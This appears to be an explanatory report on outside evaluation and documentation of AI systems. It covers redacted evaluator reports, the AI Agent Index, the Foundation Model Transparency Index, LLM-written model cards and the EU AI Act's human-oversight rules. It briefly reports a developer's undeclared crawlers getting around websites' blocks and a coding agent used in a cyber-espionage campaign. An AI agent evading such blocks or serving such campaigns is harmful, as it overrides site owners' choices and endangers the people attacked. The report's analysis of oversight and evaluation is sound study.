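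Under its terms, Apollo can also publish what an employee said in those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee can therefore point Apollo towards a problem, but Apollo can't use their word alone as evidence. The rule has some justification, since employees can be wrong about work outside their own team. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers at least know where to be careful.

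Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These reasons can be hard to tell apart, because evidence of a serious flaw in a company's training methods would usually be confidential as well.

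Transluce can also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which has authority over the company, can then check whether the redacted version gives a different impression of the findings, although the public still has to trust the committee.

Evaluators who see more don't necessarily get to publish more. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could publish little of the best evidence. Transluce will see less at OpenAI, but it might be able to show readers more of the evidence for its findings on released models.

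### Reading a report whose best evidence is missing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redaction. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. A table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

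A redaction might lead a reader to suspect that Anthropic had something to hide. The reasonable degree of suspicion depends on how likely the company was to redact favourable evidence too. Suppose a company redacts unfavourable evidence 90% of the time and favourable evidence 80% of the time. Seeing a redaction then raises the odds that the evidence is unfavourable by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If the company redacted favourable evidence 10% of the time, the factor would be 9.

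Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would keep details of how it trains better models confidential whether or not they reflected well on it, so the redactions alone are weak evidence of a cover-up. However, readers have to take Anthropic's explanation largely on trust.

The evidence left after redaction can also mislead. Suppose an evaluator sees ten pieces of evidence, six of which indicate a large speed-up. If the company redacts five of those six and one of the other four, readers will see four pieces, only one of which indicates a large speed-up. If they trust the evaluator's judgement, they would do better to rely on the evaluator's conclusion from all ten pieces than to draw their own from the four.

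METR's estimate depends heavily on that judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. The published conclusion shows how METR resolved the uncertainty, but other experts can't examine the same material and reach a different conclusion. METR had also read Anthropic's private estimate of just under two during its work, so its own figure doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's.

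A second evaluator could provide one by working from the same redacted material without seeing METR's answer or Anthropic's. If that evaluator already had access inside the company, the company would give up little extra secrecy.

Readers can use a redaction statement to judge whether a report leaves out anything important. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers can therefore judge that report's argument largely from the published text. They know that they can't do this with the November assessment. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, they know only that OpenAI had to approve the post, so they are less able to tell whether anything important is missing.

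So the November assessment is good evidence that evaluators with substantial access, who took no payment, believed Anthropic had sped up a lot. It helps outsiders much less in deciding whether the speedup was a factor of 1.3 or a factor of 3.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Anthropic and OpenAI accepted these evaluators voluntarily, although both have pledged under a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require audits of large frontier developers, the bigger companies that build the most advanced models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law and assess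 its internal controls for doing so.

The Illinois law also has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require independent audits.

A compliance audit is a different task from METR's. DLA Piper (2026) notes that all three states require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Since developers write their own frameworks, an auditor could find that a company had fully followed a weak one. METR asked in August's case whether "less than two" was the most informative way to describe 1.97. A compliance auditor might only confirm that the company had assessed its risks and reported them on time.

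## The AI Agent Index and the recording of system properties

Most people who want to know what safeguards an AI product has have to rely on what the company publishes, which may be spread over help pages, policies, blog posts and technical papers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) is a public database that turns this material into comparable records of 30 AI agents. It has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Some fields record basic facts such as the price, and others record system properties, such as which actions need the user's approval and how someone can stop the agent.

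The researchers used AI models with web search to list 95 candidate agents. To qualify, an agent had to do most of its work independently, be open to the public and handle general tasks without the user having to program it. It also had to be prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The final 30 are 12 chat assistants, five agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

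Seven of the authors filled in the fields. Each handled certain categories of fields for all 30 agents, instead of every field for a few agents. One person could therefore apply the same idea of a "guardrail" to every agent, so differences between entries were less likely to come from differences between annotators. But if that person misunderstands a field, all 30 entries may be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

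### What an empty field means

When annotators had no answer to write down, they used one of three standard marks.

| Mark | Meaning | What it would mean for the "emergency stop" field |
|---|---|---|
| None found | The annotator found no public information | The agent may or may not have a stop control |
| None | The annotator confirmed that there is none | Users have no way to stop the agent |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't apply to this agent | There is nothing to record |

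They also had two working marks, "UNSURE" for information that might exist somewhere and "TODO" for fields to revisit.

For a business choosing an agent, a mark of "None" may be a reason to reject the product, while "None found" is a reason to ask the developer. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four agents that can act on their own, including HubSpot's and IBM's, but those agents may have an undocumented stop button.

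The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 agents and used "None" or "Unknown" when no information was available, so a reader who sees "None" under safety testing can't tell whether the developer did no testing or published nothing about it.

Even with better marks in the records, a summary can easily lose the distinction between an undocumented property and an absent one. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of whether the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. Their heading for this finding was that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature". The records support only the weaker claim that most developers don't document whether their agents disclose it.

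The marks can also be mixed up in individual entries. The entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives "Not applicable" for the parent company. But the question applies to any company, so if Anthropic has no parent, the right mark is "None". The difference hardly matters here, but the same mistake in a field about outside testing would make a missing safeguard look like a question that doesn't apply.

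"None found" is stronger evidence of absence in some fields than in others. A company that paid for an outside safety test and did well would normally advertise it, so silence is some evidence that no such test took place. Silence about internal monitoring is weaker evidence, because a company may keep those details private for security reasons. The annotators covered documents in English and Mandarin, so they could also have missed safeguards that a German or Norwegian developer described in another language.

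### From two web pages to one entry

The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry quotes some of its sources, so readers can trace a field from source to record. One field, "Identify to humans?", records whether the agent identifies itself as AI to people other than its user, and whether its output carries a marker such as a watermark.

The annotator used two Anthropic documents. In the first, the company wrote that watermarking is mostly used for images, which it did not offer, and that it was following work on the subject. The annotator copied this statement into the field. The second, Anthropic's usage policy, forbids customers to use Claude to convince someone that they are talking to a human. The annotator summarised this rule and added that it implies Claude deployments must not hide that they are AI.

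The last step is an inference, because the policy governs what customers may do and doesn't establish whether Claude Code identifies itself as an AI when, for example, it writes a message on a programmer's behalf. In a stricter entry, the annotator would have written "None found" for the agent's own behaviour and then given the policy as background. The annotator marked the inference with the word "implying" and linked to an archived copy of each source, so a careful reader can trace the reasoning, but a reader who only counts empty fields will count this one as answered.

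Other fields in the entry raise the same problem. The fields for risks evaluated and for safety results contain the same sentence, which notes that the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on agentic misuse. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) The sentence doesn't include what the tests found. Opus 4.5 is also a model that Claude Code can run, rather than Claude Code itself, and annotators were instructed to leave out tests of the underlying model unless the context made them relevant.

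Staufer and colleagues seem to have had trouble deciding which agents have system cards of their own. They list four in their findings (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in a case study later in the paper.

### How the researchers checked the entries

A second annotator reviewed every entry. The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%), which the annotators settled by discussion. Staufer and colleagues call the review independent, but they don't say that the second annotator filled in the fields from scratch. Filled fields average 14 words, and two people writing such answers separately would probably have differed more often. The low figure may therefore show that reviewers found the existing entries acceptable, which is easier to achieve than two people reaching the same answer.

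The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to check the annotations. For each field, they gave the model the field's definition, the existing annotation and a list of known sources, and told it to search the web for primary sources about the product. In a second step, the model used its findings to write a proposed entry with links, a confidence rating and notes on any discrepancy.

An annotator then made the decision, using a purpose-built viewer that showed the human entry and the AI's version side by side. The annotator checked the AI's sources before changing anything.

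Neither check was blind, because the AI had the existing annotation in its instructions at both steps and the person saw both versions. This matters little when the AI finds a page that contradicts "None found", since the annotator can open the page and check, but it matters more when the two versions agree. The AI may have looked for support for the entry it was given, and an annotator who sees two matching answers has little reason to search again. The researchers could have reduced this problem by leaving the annotation out of the first search and comparing the results afterwards. They also don't report how many entries the AI check changed, so readers can't use it to estimate how often the original annotators were wrong.

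Finally, on 12 December 2025, the researchers emailed each company a link to its draft entries, explained what "None found" meant and invited corrections by 11 January. By publication, 23% of the companies had responded in some form, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Nobody with inside knowledge is known to have confirmed the details for the other 26 agents. A company's silence doesn't mean that it agreed with its entries. It may have stayed silent because the request arrived just before the end-of-year holidays, or because it had done no safety testing and would gain nothing by having "None found" changed to "None".

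### What the Index found

| Finding | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Known security incidents or reported concerns | 8 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The annotators found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of these, 135 were among the 240 fields about safety and evaluation, so 56% of those fields were empty. The other 92 were among the remaining 1,110 fields, of which about 8% were empty. Developers publish much more about what their agents are and what they cost than about how safe they are.

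The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy have any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, but tests of those models aren't enough to predict how an agent built on them will act, because its behavior also depends on its tools and permissions.

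The count of 135 is a rough measure, though. One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and it may be empty for an agent that has had none. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and its incidents field records its use in a cyber-espionage campaign. Counting filled fields gives that incident the same weight as a published safety test in measuring transparency.

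A larger limit is that Staufer and colleagues did not test how any agent behaves, though they sometimes opened accounts to look at an agent's interface. The Index therefore records mainly what developers and others have written about the agents. A developer that documents a faulty stop button gets a fuller entry than one that leaves a working stop button undocumented.

A system's documentation sometimes differs from its behaviour. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, publishes the names its web software uses to identify itself to websites. Staufer and colleagues cite a report by the website security company Cloudflare that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers to get around sites' blocks. Researchers could test some fields quite easily, for example by sending an agent to a website they control and checking how it identifies itself.

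An accurate entry can also become outdated within a few months. The Index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025, and its entry for Claude Code records that the agent needs permission to run commands and edit files. Auto mode has since become the default. The entry gives release dates but no version number, so a reader has to notice the age of the Index to realise that the answer may have changed.

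Even in 2025, the permission field alone was incomplete. The entry's autonomy field adds that Claude Code can take several steps without approval when the user turns on automatic approval. Annotators were also instructed to record whether one approval covers later actions and whether the user can withdraw it, but the entry includes neither.

### How another index scored companies

The process behind *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how often such records are wrong. The index scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses the energy it used to train its flagship model, with one point for each indicator satisfied. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

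Two people scored each indicator independently. They disagreed on 138 of 1,300, or 10.6%, about four times the rate of discrepancies in the AI Agent Index, even though deciding whether to give a point should be easier than writing a description. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but such a gap would be expected if seeing an existing answer makes people less likely to dispute it.

Raw agreement was 89.4%. The average score at that stage was about 31 out of 100, and two people who each awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). That gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.75, which is good, but a fair number of scores still depended on judgement.

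Wan and colleagues also used AI differently. For the six companies without reports of their own, people and an AI agent separately searched the same kinds of sources for information. For the average company, the AI found more than the people did on 13 of the 100 indicators and less on eight.

The AI was best at finding information about how companies distribute and monitor their models, which is scattered over many pages. People did better on training data and computing power, where the answer tends to be deep inside a few long documents. The AI also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts still had to judge what it found. Specialists who spent weeks searching still missed relevant material on about one indicator in eight, which is a reason to read "None found" cautiously in the AI Agent Index.

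The companies also contributed much more than the agent developers did. Each received its initial scores and had a week to start responding, and many followed up with emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points, to 41. Staufer and colleagues might have been able to fill many of the empty fields if agent developers had engaged as much.

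A score that depends on such exchanges partly measures how hard a company tries. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more scored considerably higher. IBM wrote its own report and scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney did not and each scored 14.

Most missing points are ambiguous in the same way as an undifferentiated "None", because a company scores zero whether it has no policy or keeps its policy private. Wan and colleagues made a useful exception for information that a company doesn't have. The company can still earn the point by admitting this and naming who does have the information, such as the cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used, so readers at least know whom to ask.

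The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a decline in transparency. Some of the drop does reflect less disclosure, since AI21 Labs reported its computing and energy use in 2024 and stopped in 2025. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed, so the 17-point drop doesn't measure how much transparency declined.

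### Model cards written by AI

Developers also write records of their own models. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 as structured summaries of a trained model's purpose, evaluation, performance and limitations. The format became widespread, but *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sections on evaluation and limitations are often missing or incomplete. Laws now also require some documentation, which adds to the demand for cheaper ways to produce it.

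In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (August 2026) tried to have AI write model cards. They chose 48 popular models on Hugging Face that had detailed cards, removed those cards and gave the remaining files to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with any research paper about the model. Gemini had to fill in a standard template, cite a source for each piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the files did not contain the answer.

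Toma and colleagues counted 26 of the 48 model cards (54%) as entirely correct and most of the others as having a single wrong section. They conclude that AI can write and standardise model cards with minimal human involvement.

That conclusion rests on a jury of AI models. The two main jurors were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 decided when they disagreed. No person verified the errors the jury flagged or looked for errors it had missed. Because some sets of files were too long, the jurors received only the files that each card cited, so they couldn't detect when an uncited file contradicted the card.

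Zhang and colleagues' results show that how much editing appears to improve a card can depend on the choice of AI judge. They had two people and three AI judges rate 100 generated cards from 1 to 5, before and after another AI edited them. For one editor's cards, one AI judge's average rating rose from 3.1 to 4.6, while another's stayed at about 2.9. Both people thought the edited cards were better, but their average ratings for those cards differed by more than half a point.

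In another test in Toma and colleagues' paper, people did check the work. An older Gemini model rearranged the 48 original cards to fit the template, with instructions to add nothing. Human reviewers compared the results with checklists of the facts in the originals. They found invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 sections (10.2%), and only 11 of the 48 cards needed no correction of this kind.

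The AI jury found only about 31 wrong sections in the new cards, or roughly 2%, even though writing a card from scratch should be harder than rearranging one. The newer model may have been more accurate, and the two tests defined errors differently, but a lenient jury would produce the same drop. Without human labels for at least a sample of the new cards, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

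A card can also be entirely correct because it omits information. About a third of sections were empty in both the generated cards and the originals, but the empty sections were different.

| Section | Empty in human-written cards, of 48 | Empty in AI-written cards, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| How to use the model | 0 | 9 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Preparation of evaluation data | 36 | 20 |

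Someone deciding whether to use a model probably needs its caveats and licence more than details of how the developers prepared the evaluation data. The card that the researchers removed may have been the only file with this information. If so, Gemini's "Insufficient information" was correct, but a person who knew the model could have supplied it. Zhang and colleagues likewise found a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness in the AI systems they compared.

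A small number of corrections also doesn't justify minimal checking, because reviewers have to find the errors before they can correct them. If a card has one wrong section among about 21 filled ones, correcting it takes a minute, but a reviewer who reads five sections at random has only a 24% chance of reaching it (5/21).

Toma and colleagues suggest concentrating review of the rearranged cards on the sections where errors were most common. The two worst, intended users and ethical considerations, accounted for 30 of the 147 faulty sections, so a reviewer who read only those would miss the other 117. Invented statements about intended users are also fairly harmless compared with a wrong licence or a wrong description of the training data.

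The citations in the new cards should make a full check quicker, since about 60% of the errors the jury flagged were mismatches between the card and its sources. Even so, a reviewer may need to open more than the cited file. The card for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3 listed the audio input as 80 channels and cited the research paper, but the model's configuration file lists 128.

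## The EU AI Act's rules on oversight and records

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires detailed records for "high-risk" AI systems and requires providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as education, credit scoring and hiring (Annex III). The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

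Suppose a provider sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and recommends whom to interview. The deployer is a retail chain with 400 applications for store manager jobs. The software recommends 40 applicants, and a recruiter makes the final choice.

Providers of Annex III systems can sometimes conclude that their system is not high-risk after all, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. But this exception never covers systems that profile people, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. Software that scores applicants on their career histories would almost certainly be profiling them.

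### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

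The rules will cover systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the provider sold its first copy of the hiring software in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. A company that regularly retrains its model would find it harder to rely on this exemption, though much depends on which changes count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

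### What Article 14 requires

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the hiring software might have a button that pauses the ranking, and its instructions might limit how many applications a recruiter reviews in an hour.

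The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt

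A recruiter could have all five abilities and still approve everything. The physicians in the heart-sound study were free to disagree with the AI, but they accepted about 42% of its answers in the block where every AI answer was wrong.

Article 14 describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. It singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, which would include the hiring software. It doesn't mention under-reliance, although a recruiter who overrides a good recommendation can also deny a suitable applicant an interview.

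The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception could be large, since police and border authorities are obvious users of such systems.

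The second person catches more errors when the two work independently. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, they will both confirm 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second person adopts the first one's verdict half the time, they will both confirm 12% (0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict.

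### What the provider has to document

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before placing the system on the market, and to keep the documentation up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. The table shows some of them, with invented entries for the hiring software.

| Required information | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose and version | Ranks applications for jobs in retail; version 4.2 |
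| Expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups | Overlooks 10% of suitable applicants, and 20% of those who trained abroad |
| Testing methods, with signed and dated reports | Tested on 5,000 past applications that a panel of recruiters had judged |
| Assessment of the human oversight measures needed | Recruiters need to see the main reasons for each score |
| Changes over the system's life | Since version 4.1, career breaks no longer lower the score |

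These entries would provide several kinds of information that the AI Agent Index often lacked. Each entry identifies the version of the system it describes, and the provider must include the system's expected accuracy even if it is unflattering.

The provider writes this documentation for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether products comply. The Act does not require the provider to publish it, so applicants may never learn about the 20% figure. The retail chain receives instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy and oversight measures. Small and mid-sized companies may give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce.

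### Logs and the deployer's duties

High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. They don't have to include what each person decided or how long they took. They also don't have to include the input from searches that found no match, so an auditor couldn't use the minimum log to find people the system failed to recognise.

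The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers must do. The retail chain would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months
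- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them

Before using such a system in the workplace, an employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. If the employer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

The Act's training duty for overseers is stricter than its general duty on AI literacy. Under the 2026 amendments, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires that the recruiter have the competence and training for the task.

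Under Article 18, the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. The chain must keep its logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. If the chain deleted its logs after six months, an applicant who complained in the seventh could still get an authority to look up the software's expected accuracy, but the log of what the software did with that application would be gone.

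### What the recruiter sees, does and writes down

For each application, the recruiter sees the CV, the score, the recommendation and the main reasons for it. The software gives application 217 a score of 41 and recommends against an interview, citing "no recent management experience". The recruiter opens the CV and finds that the applicant ran a shop in Brazil for six years. The software has misread a foreign job title. The recruiter overrides the recommendation, invites the applicant and reports the error.

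A careful employer could keep the following record of this decision, but much of it would go beyond what the Act explicitly requires.

| Entry in the record | Invented entry | Explicit duty in Articles 12, 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Time, score and recommendation | 3 March, 9:14; score 41; do not interview | Automatic logs, but with no fixed contents for hiring systems |
| Name of the reviewer | The recruiter's name | The employer must assign a competent person, but the log need not name them |
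| Reviewer's view before seeing the score | Interview | None |
| Final decision | Interview | The reviewer must be able to override the system |
| Reason and evidence | Six years as a shop manager, on page 2 of the CV | None |
| Follow-up | Reported foreign job titles to the provider | Monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider |

An employer that kept only the automatic logs might be unable to show that anyone had read the CV. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It wants evidence of who the reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, when they must intervene, whom they should alert and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For example, the retail chain could require the recruiter to alert the head of personnel after finding three similar errors in a week.

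The recruiter found this error only by opening an application that the software had rejected. A recruiter with little time is more likely to read the 40 recommended applications than the other 360. If the software has wrongly rejected 18 of those 360, nobody will notice unless someone reads some of them.

### Standards and guidance

Article 14 doesn't define "effectively" or explain how to keep a recruiter aware of automation bias. The EU is leaving much of that detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission reviews each finished standard and decides whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls a "presumption of conformity".

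The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, covers providers' quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is about its publication by the European standards bodies. The Official Journal listed the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

The standards most relevant to reviewers are at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft standard on logging that went out for comment in May. The draft on human oversight followed in August, and DIN, the German standards body, accepted comments until 7 October.

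The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the oversight draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. For biometric identification, another clause covers ways to keep reviewers independent, which Article 14 leaves open. These clauses could still change before the standard is final.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and the 2026 amendments require these guidelines to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well. The amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law, but none for the guidelines on oversight and record-keeping. Some national authorities have published their own advice. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guide to Article 14 that includes "forced error" measures for raising awareness. An employer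 that planted errors among real recommendations would have to correct any that its recruiters missed before an applicant lost an interview because of them.

### The case against requiring only awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act addresses automation bias too weakly and in the wrong place. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation in the legislative history for why it names only this one. An opinion by the European Parliament had referred to experiments and called for safety by design and training to overcome the bias, but the final text requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

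A provider might meet that requirement with a notice on the screen. Awareness may help somewhat. In Skitka's experiment, explaining automation bias to the students reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Similarly, a recruiter who has read a warning may check recommendations more carefully but not open more of the rejected applications.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter has to review, how much training they get and whether anyone holds them accountable. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, and Article 26 doesn't mention it. If the retail chain gives its recruiter an hour for 400 applications, or nine seconds each, a warning on the screen won't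 make up for the lack of time.

They propose reading the two articles together, so that employers would also have to address the causes they control. This is reasonable, because a recruiter who doesn't know about automation bias arguably lacks the "necessary competence" that Article 26 requires. But it is an interpretation, and an employer could argue that the legislators would have mentioned the bias in Article 26 if they had meant employers to address it.

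The focus on one bias could also lead a cautious provider to design software that makes recruiters doubt good recommendations. The resulting mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants, while the provider could cite a high rate of overrides as evidence of active oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have preferred this kind of mistake because it leaves people in charge, but they would rather have a rule that covers all relevant biases.

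### Proving that automation bias occurred

The duty is also hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" requires the measures to work, so a provider has not done enough just by displaying a warning. On that reading, a court could treat automation bias as evidence of a breach, but someone would first have to prove that it occurred.

One bad decision is weak evidence of automation bias, because a recruiter may follow a wrong recommendation for other reasons. Suppose an unbiased recruiter would agree with 10% of the software's wrong recommendations and a biased one with 30%. One such agreement triples the odds that the recruiter is biased. If the recruiter agreed with six out of 20 wrong recommendations, the odds would be multiplied by about 22 (3⁶ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴). But a court would need to know which 20 recommendations were wrong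 and how an unbiased recruiter would have judged them.

Re-creating the situation as an experiment could provide that evidence, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too expensive in most cases. They think courts will mainly rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings and training the recruiter received and check the time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions. The Act's record-keeping rules would be essential for this. If the logs show when the software produced a score but not when the recruiter opened the CV, the expert will have little evidence of how long the recruiter spent on it.

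People may disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that promises its hiring software will select applicants from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate of 30% is 75% of the men's rate of 40%, which fails the provider's test. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the provider's threshold.

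The threshold is too crude for numbers this small. With seven places and two groups of ten, one group must get three places or fewer, so the selection would fail the test whatever the software did. The retail chain's 400 applications would allow a more useful comparison, but only if someone looked at the rates across all of them. A recruiter who checks one application at a time could find every decision defensible and never notice the pattern.

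Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does. They call testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to find it too expensive to require everywhere. The standards bodies seem to be at least considering some form of this testing, since the draft oversight standard has a clause on testing for automation bias.

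### Hiring and lending professionals with fair and unfair AI

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes its experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from a "generic" AI that discriminated and others with recommendations from an AI that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

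The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI. Their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, although their own prejudices still affected the results.

People who follow unfair advice as often as fair advice may not notice the difference, or may notice it and not mind. The follow-up interviews give some support to the second explanation, because participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Article 14 requires the ability to override, but that ability is of limited use to a recruiter who doesn't know when overriding is justified.

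The first explanation is plausible too, because discrimination is hard to see in individual recommendations. Suppose the hiring software recommends 40% of men and 30% of equally qualified women. If recruiters follow 80% of its recommendations regardless of sex and decide the remaining cases fairly, the gap shrinks only from ten percentage points to eight. Correcting the software would remove much more of the gap than asking recruiters to compensate. The researchers also consulted experts on fairness in AI, who recommended designing oversight as a whole system instead of relying on the individual overseer.

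### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can therefore do harm by making it seem safe for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, agencies and software companies can also shift the blame to the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

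The invented provider of hiring software knows that its product overlooks 20% of suitable applicants who trained abroad, twice the overall rate. The provider could fix the software, or sell it as it is and instruct recruiters to look out for these applicants. If 50 suitable applicants trained abroad, the software would overlook about ten of them, and the recruiter would have to find those ten among hundreds of rejections. The instruction would cost the provider almost nothing, and it would let the retail chain blame the recruiter for missing suitable applicants.

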